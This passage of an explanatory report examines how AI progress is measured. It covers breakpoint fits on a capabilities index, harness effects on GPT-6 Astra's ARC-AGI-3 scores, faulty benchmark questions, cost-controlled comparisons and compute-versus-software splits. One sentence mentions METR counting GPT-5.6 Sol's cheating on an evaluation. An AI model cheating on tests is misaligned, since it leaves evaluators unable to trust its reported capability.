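The faster gains later in the table suggest that progress sped up sometime in 2024. To find when, Epoch AI took the 17 record-holders from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

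Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise a model for each extra parameter. The two-line model scored better on both measures, and did so in 90% of random resamples of the data by AIC and about 80% by BIC. The estimates varied widely across resamples, though, with the later rate between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one and the breakpoint anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

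In September 2026, Epoch AI published a different account, which sorted the record-holders into reasoning and non-reasoning models and fitted a separate line to each group, without requiring the lines to meet. The frontier rose 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 14 points a year for reasoning models, starting with o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024.

On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the old rate. This jump helps explain why the first analysis put the change in April, five months before OpenAI released any reasoning model. That analysis used lines that had to meet, so it could not show a jump, and the steeper line had to start early to reach the high scores that came later. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it crosses the other in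 early February 2024. No event in April is therefore needed to explain the first analysis's date.

### A single step or a continuing acceleration

A faster rate after 2024 does not show whether the rate is still rising. If it is, the next few years should bring more points per year than the last two, whereas a single step up would mean steady growth at the new rate. On Epoch AI's reasoning trend, steady growth would take the record to about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176.

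Dividing the record into periods gives a rough check:

| Period | Days | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 464 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini | 84 | 6.6 | 29 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | 329 | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 306 | 12.5 | 15 |

If progress were still accelerating, the last rate should be higher than the one before it, but the two are the same. This looks more like a jump followed by steady growth at a faster rate. However, Claude Fable 5's interval alone means the last rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year, so we can't rule out a moderate further acceleration.

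*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves on four measures, tested the alternatives more formally. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and two indices that Epoch AI built for the purpose. One covers mathematics, with individual questions from several benchmarks that range from school competitions to research problems. The other uses WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks. These were the eight curves:

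| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | Can jump and change once |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one breakpoint | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
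| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises with a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

To test the curves on the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted them to models released up to June 2024 and measured their error on later models. It then added one more model, fitted the curves again and repeated the process to the end of the data. The main measure was the average error over the following six months, but Epoch AI also measured the error on the next model alone and over three, nine and 12 months. It also checked whether a different curve performed best when it left out single data points or short stretches of data.

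The reasoning split did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index together, but several continuously accelerating curves also did well on any one of them. Epoch AI therefore could not settle on a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 is stronger than the evidence that it then followed a straight line. The split also benefited from hindsight, because Epoch AI had already linked the 2024 change to reasoning models, and testing on later data does not remove that advantage.

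WeirdML V2, the only measure that showed no acceleration, gives a model just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI points out that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions, so progress there may not have sped up. WeirdML V2 also has little earlier data, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

### How soon a new acceleration would be visible

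If AI began to speed up its own development, the index might give an early warning. Ho and colleagues tested this by simulating hundreds of models over about ten years, along with 30 benchmarks that got harder at a steady rate. In one scenario, capability started to grow twice as fast at the beginning of 2027. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and added random noise. They then estimated each model's capability from the scores alone, fitted two lines to the best models' capabilities, and flagged an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

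With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months if the doubling applied to all models. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. Surprisingly, the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the invented data contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time under some conditions. Suppose a real acceleration occurs in 10 out of 100 test periods and the method catches all 10. At that average rate, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90 periods, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation, together with other evidence.

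They also ran the method on the real data, where it found a breakpoint in April 2024 and a pace 1.95 times as fast afterwards. Their threshold for an alarm was 2, so the method would have narrowly missed the clearest change of pace in the data. New records have also come only about every 53 days since September 2024, so a three-month window contains just one or two, and steps like the one to GPT-5.5 Pro can easily mislead.

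### Whether a point always means the same thing

All these comparisons assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of capability in 2023 as in 2026. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure can support this assumption. It compares the ECI to IQ. A higher ECI score probably does mean a more capable model, just as a higher IQ score suggests a more intelligent person. But the spacing of IQ scores comes from how the test designers set up the scale, and nobody has shown that the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145.

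The S-curve determines how far apart models are on the index. In the invented example above, going from 50% to 73% on benchmark X counted as one unit of capability, and so did going from 73% to 88%. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, the second step would count as only about two-thirds of the first. Ho and colleagues tried such a straight line on their real data, and it fitted about as well as the S-curve, so we can't tell from the data which spacing is right.

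This makes little difference to the broad trend. According to the essay, replacing the models' index scores with their ranks gives a very similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. The choice of scale matters much more when someone compares the index with a time horizon in plain hours. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the index, a good but unremarkable step. On the values the essay uses, the time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes between the two models. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. METR's logarithmic scale, which is also a choice, avoids this conclusion.

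A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, or the reverse, so the index alone can't prove that progress is linear in any deeper sense. But a smooth change of scale can't create a sudden jump or a sharp bend. For the scale to have caused one in 2024, it would have to be uneven at just the level the best models had reached that year.

The essay proposes a reason for such an uneven spot. People design benchmarks to separate the models of their time, and most of the many new ones from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills at which reasoning models are strongest. "General capability" on the index may therefore have come to depend more on those skills. A model that was especially good at them would then rise quickly, even if its other abilities improved at the old rate. As evidence, the essay reports that the newer benchmarks have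 slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones on average, so they separate models more sharply.

METR's tasks could have the same problem. Its suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones that require many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 60% of the time. A small improvement per step can therefore produce a large improvement on long tasks. The best models' scores began to climb faster at about the time they mastered the short tasks, so the essay suggests that steady progress may only have looked like an acceleration. If so, the index and the time horizon agree about 2024 because they share a flaw, and neither is independent evidence for the other.

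WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark that doesn't change over time, and it showed no acceleration, which fits this explanation. That result also fits Epoch AI's explanations, so it doesn't settle the matter. The essay calls its own evidence "far from conclusive".

Ho and colleagues ran two checks of part of the objection. In one, they dropped a random selection of benchmarks in each of 100 trials and recalculated the trend. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, or about 13 points on the published scale. The overall rate of progress therefore doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. But random removal leaves the mix of old and new benchmarks roughly unchanged, so it can't rule out an effect from the wave of new ones.

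They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared those on which major developers had published results with those on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about a fifth of a year's progress, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. This is some reassurance about tuning, but it does little to address the essay's main concern, because benchmarks can favour reasoning models even if no developer trains for the tests.

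A better test would give the same large set of questions to models from before and after 2024, with enough easy and hard ones to measure both groups well. Epoch AI's mathematics index comes closest and shows an acceleration. However, most of its benchmarks date from 2024 or later, and according to the essay, these separate models more sharply than the index's one older benchmark.

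## GPT-6 Astra's two scores: how test conditions and spending change comparisons

The ECI and the time horizon both combine results from many individual tests, so any problems with how evaluators ran those tests also affect them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

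ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline, and wasted moves lower the score even if it finishes the game. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only about 48% on the public ones. Official scores come from a "Semi-Private" set of games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to developers' servers during a test.

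### What the two harnesses do

A game can take hundreds of actions, and the harness determines what the model can still see when it chooses the next one. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it writes to itself, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier actions. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning from one action to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary when the model's context window is nearly full.

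OpenAI had complained about the official harness two months earlier, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model had to work out the game again before every action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost track of its early moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce and developers charge for).

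ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
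| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

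Astra also scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so it is hard to tell whether this is a real effect or chance.

The software around a model also affects its results outside games. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which an Astra model had to use robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with a modified version, and the average AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

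### Which score to compare with Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 held the previous record, a score of 30.16% from July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers, and it only had time to test Claude Opus 5 at High effort. Astra scored 54.8% on that harness at High, a lead of about 25 points. Using Astra's headline Standard score of 62.7%, which it reached at maximum effort, would give a lead of 33 points, and using its Provider Adapter score of 99.9% would give 70.

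Even the 25-point lead is approximate, because "High" is each developer's own label and the two models may have done very different amounts of computation. The Standard harness may also have affected their scores differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's interface. If Astra had the same handicap, its true lead would be larger.

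François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded that general-purpose settings are fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He accepted that letting developers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if evaluators clearly report settings and cost.

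Harnesses built for the test should be excluded because their scores can come largely from strategies that people built into the software. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an experiment where this happened. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness but 0% on an unfamiliar one. More recently, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claimed that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the company's own harness. If this vendor's claim about its own product holds up, Astra's lead depends on which harness is used and disappears with some harnesses.

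Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in the Standard harness adds 55 of those points, and then changing Astra's harness adds the other 37. There is no single correct split, because the gain from each change depends on which is made first. For GPT-5.6 Sol, retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points, though this was measured on the public games.

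OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar problem. The Decoder compared it with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI had used a different harness and the public games. ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the Semi-Private ones. Yet with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, so it isn't clear which model the mismatch favours.

A harness can also change without getting a new name. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8 (which scored 1.5%), it rewrote the standard instructions to encourage models to carry information forward. ARC Prize said in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that it would not retest the six earlier models because doing so would cost an estimated $40,000. Older tests, such as the one in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%, therefore probably used different instructions.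 Some of the rise in scores since then may be due to the new wording.

### Changed questions, faulty questions and full marks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, as part of a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on this corrected set.

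A change like this has little effect on weak models' scores but can raise strong models' scores substantially. Suppose seven of 50 problems have wrong official answers and an evaluator removes them. A model that solves two of the remaining problems would go from 4% to 4.7%, while one that solves all 43 would go from 86% to 100% without any improvement in ability. The correction can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 98%, but it could easily produce a misleading gap between two strong models scored on different versions of the test.

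Faulty questions can distort scores even if the question set stays the same. SWE-bench Verified uses software tests to check models' solutions to 500 programming problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so a model could write correct code for every problem and still score well below 100%.

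OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. A model that has seen a solution may even reproduce details that a faulty test requires but the problem description omits. A newer model that scores higher on such a benchmark may be better at programming or may just have seen more of the answers. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

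Scores near 100% also make comparisons difficult. Astra's Provider Adapter scores are all between 96.7% and 99.9%, and the highest came from High effort, not the maximum. Each setting was run only once, so these small differences are weak evidence of which setting is better. A successor could improve on 99.9% by at most 0.1 percentage points, however much more capable it was. On the corrected Tier 4 set, one problem is worth 2.3 percentage points, roughly the gap between Astra's score and 100%.

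ARC Prize can still compare models by the number of actions they take. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A better model could use fewer actions still, even with the score at its ceiling.

### Progress at a fixed price

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the progress on benchmarks accompanied higher inference spending. The researchers calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price available at the time, taken from archived web pages. Their largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models and covers GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The other two benchmarks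 are mock mathematics competition problems and SWE-bench Verified, for which they had only 21 prices.

They then fitted two equations to the scores:

logit(score) = a + b × time

logit(score) = a + c × time + d × log(price)

The logit reverses the S-curve that METR and Epoch AI use, so scores of 50%, 73% and 88% become 0, 1 and 2. In the first equation, b is the overall rate of progress, and in the second, c is the rate among models that cost the same to run. If c is much smaller than b, much of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending.

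For their main comparison, Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. Among the remaining models, progress on GPQA Diamond fell by roughly half once they controlled for price, from 1.30 units a year to 0.68. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. The reduction was smaller on the other two benchmarks, at 15% for the mathematics problems and 19% for SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that these two benefited more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model.

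The finding of "roughly half" doesn't hold for the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond. Their rate of progress was 1.00 with or without the control for price. The main sample also includes cheap models that were the best value at their price, so much of the effect may arise because expensive models usually beat cheap ones released around the same time. However, the best score available below a fixed price rose more slowly than the overall record, which supports the broader conclusion that spending mattered on this benchmark.

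The same money buys more computation each year because hardware gets cheaper and competition lowers providers' margins, so holding the price fixed doesn't hold computation fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can run, and then adjusted for cheaper hardware. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better methods. The 90% interval was roughly 1.5- to 7-fold on GPQA Diamond.

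Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year. Both trends are possible because record scores take much more computation. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

ARC Prize's policy limits spending to $10,000 per run, but on ARC-AGI-3, all of Astra's runs and the Claude Opus 4.8 run cost more than that. If evaluators enforce a limit for one model and waive it for the next, the later model gets more chances to finish its games. But a more expensive run doesn't always score higher. Astra's most expensive run cost almost $50,000 and scored 35.2%, while its highest-scoring run cost less than $19,000.

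### Comparing AI with people at equal cost

Human performance is another fixed reference point for comparing models, but people and AI often get very different budgets. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, around 19 times what a person would have earned for completing one. This estimate assumes that the Semi-Private set still had 55 games, as it did when ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8.

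In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that takes such costs into account, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the experts on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget includes the agent's tokens and the computation for its experiments, which have no fixed limit in METR's time horizon measurements.

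METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. By April 2026, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model suggested that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. METR valued that work at $150 an hour and rounded the total to $2,500.

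METR then let six AI models work alone on a recent version of the program, with up to $10,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, the amount at which its gain of about 1.3% matched what people would have gained for the same money. By the end of its run, it had gained only about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would have brought about 4%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress at first, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs.

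The dollar values depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At the lowest estimate, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. The measure is therefore better at separating models that make real progress from those that make none than at ranking two strong models.

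Some of the measured gains were also of limited use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Other changes were tuned too closely to the contest's exact target. The method also leaves out people working with AI, which may be where most of the benefit lies. If an agent keeps up with people at every budget, the two curves never cross, so the agent has no expenditure horizon.

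### What has to be the same

An evaluator can credit a higher score to a newer model only after testing both models on the same questions, with the same instructions, tools and scoring rules. The scoring rules can matter as much as the questions, as METR found when it tried different ways of counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. The questions should be new to both models and hard enough to leave room for improvement. The evaluator should also run each model several times to measure how much its score varies by chance.

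Using the same harness for both models is necessary but may not be enough. A harness that discards private reasoning hurts a model more if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning. Evaluators can test each model twice, once in a common harness and once with the general-purpose settings its developer recommends. If the newer model scores higher both times by a similar margin, the harness probably isn't the reason. If it scores higher only with its own settings, the improvement depends on the model and software together.

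Comparisons also need to account for spending, because effort labels don't guarantee equal budgets. Ideally, evaluators would report scores at several cost levels or give each model the same amount of money, as some researchers have done with open mathematical problems. This means paying to run the older model again, which ARC Prize decided it couldn't afford after changing its instructions.

The comparison between Astra and Claude Opus 5 meets only some of these conditions. Both models took the Semi-Private test at High effort in ARC Prize's official harness, but each was run only once, they had no common budget, and their interfaces may have differed. Astra's 25-point lead makes it likely that it is better at these games, but the exact size of the lead shouldn't be used to calculate a rate of progress.

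## Dividing capability gains between computing power and better methods

A newer model may score higher than an older one on the same test, under identical conditions, because its developer used the same methods with more training compute. The higher score alone therefore doesn't show that the developer's research has improved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold each year, so a new frontier model usually has a large advantage over its predecessors even with the same methods.

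Researchers usually separate the two causes by estimating what the extra compute would have achieved alone and attributing the rest to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that extra labour and machinery can't explain. But any error in the compute estimate ends up in the remainder, where it looks like better or worse methods.

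### What software efficiency measures

Software efficiency rises when better algorithms or better training data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Suppose training a model to a certain score took 10^25 calculations last year and takes only 2 × 10^24 with this year's methods, a fivefold saving. A developer that still uses 10^25 calculations should then get a model as good as last year's methods would have produced with 5 × 10^25. Researchers call that 5 × 10^25 the model's effective compute. If the developer also triples its actual compute, effective compute rises to 15 times last year's 10^25.

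A method that reaches an old capability with less compute doesn't always help to reach a new one. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation cut the compute needed to nearly match the earlier model by more than thirtyfold, but it gives no way to surpass it.

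Catch-up progress is the rate at which existing capabilities get cheaper to train. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the highest capability available. The price of using a model is a separate measure, and it fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year in the estimates that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites. Developers often use extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run, which lowers its price but makes its training less efficient.

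### A sixfold saving each year

Ho and colleagues estimated software efficiency with the same capability scores that underlie the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that capability depends on training compute like this:

C = k × ln F + b

C is the model's capability, F is the number of calculations used to train it, k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b rises as software improves. With better software, a developer needs a smaller F to reach the same C.

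The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family differ in size but share the same algorithms and data, so compute should explain the differences in their capability. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units, which is a little under 3 points on the published index.

With k fixed, they calculated b for other models, leaving out those they knew or suspected were distilled, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. If b rises by 0.297 and capability stays the same, k × ln F must fall by 0.297, so the logarithm of compute falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77. Since e^1.77 is 5.9, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

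In the same equation, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. Adding the 0.30 from software gives 0.57, close to the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier. By this rough calculation, software and compute each contributed about half.

The split depends heavily on k, however, which differs between the Llama families:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from software | Yearly gain from fivefold compute | Yearly compute saving (95% interval) |
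|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 20× (7 to 50) |

The estimates therefore range from no saving to a 50-fold saving. Each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Cunningham and colleagues used a calibration of 6.5 index points per unit of log compute, which corresponds to a k of about 0.27, higher than for any of the three families. With that value, fivefold compute growth would explain about 0.44 of the 0.55 units gained each year, or roughly 80%.

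### A regression that favours compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reached a similar figure from much more data. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted this equation:

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

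The period effect measures progress that all developers share, the developer effect measures a company's own methods, and the remainder covers what is particular to one model. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, the shared effect rose by 0.69. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10^0.88 is a 7.5-fold saving in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the saving is roughly 3.5-fold a year, not far below Ho and colleagues' estimate.

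The best-known result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. For the top model in each period, Mertens and colleagues calculated compute's share of the estimated contributions to its score. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the early leader in their data, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the later one. They also broke down the improvement between the two models, from 30.2% to 84.6%:

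| Source of the improvement | Change in logit score |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Effects particular to each model | −1.3 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, but the pair is unusual because GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute and did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. If compute had grown at a more typical fivefold a year, it would have risen only about 14-fold in 20 months, adding 0.9 to the logit score. Shared progress would have added 0.7, so compute would account for a little over half of the combined gain. This regression-based split is nearly the same as the one from Ho and colleagues' average k.

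The results also change with the size of the models. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, the coefficient for compute falls from 0.79 to 0.47, while the shared period effect rises to 0.80. The same formula then gives a roughly 50-fold saving over the 20 months. This sample is small and its estimates are imprecise, but its models are closer to the frontier than those in the full sample.

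Models from a single company also vary widely in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles after accounting for compute, release period and developer. An unusually efficient release is therefore weak evidence that its developer's research has sped up.

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the computation those models use to answer questions. Including them made frontier progress appear less dependent on training compute, though compute was still the biggest factor. Software also seems to matter more for some skills than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute.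 On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from older models also fitted newer ones well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising.

### The cost of catching up

Compute matters much less for reaching a level of capability that other models have already passed. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the period their data cover. They attribute the reduction about equally to shared progress and to companies' own methods.

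Scher (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured this kind of progress more directly in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, using data from March 2023 to September 2025. For each of several score levels, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line to those models' training compute over time, and its slope gave the yearly reduction in compute needed to reach that level.

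The median saving across levels was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher considered more reliable was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. The savings at individual levels ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold. The highest figure comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first with a huge amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, but no one had made training ten times as efficient in that week.

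A critic replying to the post argued that the result depended on two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher removed both, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models get some of their score from computation at inference, which Scher's training figures leave out. After considering other evidence, Scher made an overall estimate of 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

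Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix, though they considered it less reliable than their main approach. They got a median of 10-fold, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold. Most of the apparent gap between 6-fold and 60-fold therefore comes from asking a different question and how Scher averaged his results.

### Improvements that need scale

Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that software efficiency rises tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate would mean a million-fold saving in compute. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs, so he asked where such a large gain could have come from. One possible answer is that a few improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

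In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced modern components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain in compute efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so combining the reported benefits of individual discoveries this way can greatly exaggerate progress.

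They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the gap keeps widening up to the compute levels of 2023, an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as even an early Transformer. A better balance between model size and amount of data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all other improvements together contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

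Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new discovery. Suppose a developer keeps the same modern design and trains it with more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, because the gap widens with scale, while its advantage over a standard Transformer would stay at twofold. Someone who used the LSTM as the baseline would report rapid software progress, even though only the compute had changed.

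In a simple model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. So if compute stopped growing, progress would eventually stall even if AI kept producing better algorithms.

The evidence for these findings is rather thin. The largest Transformers in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and Ho notes that the results must be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their estimate of how much the gap widens by up to 25% in either direction, the two large-scale improvements still accounted for most of the gain. However, their study ends in 2023, so it does not cover reinforcement learning for reasoning models.

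### Better data

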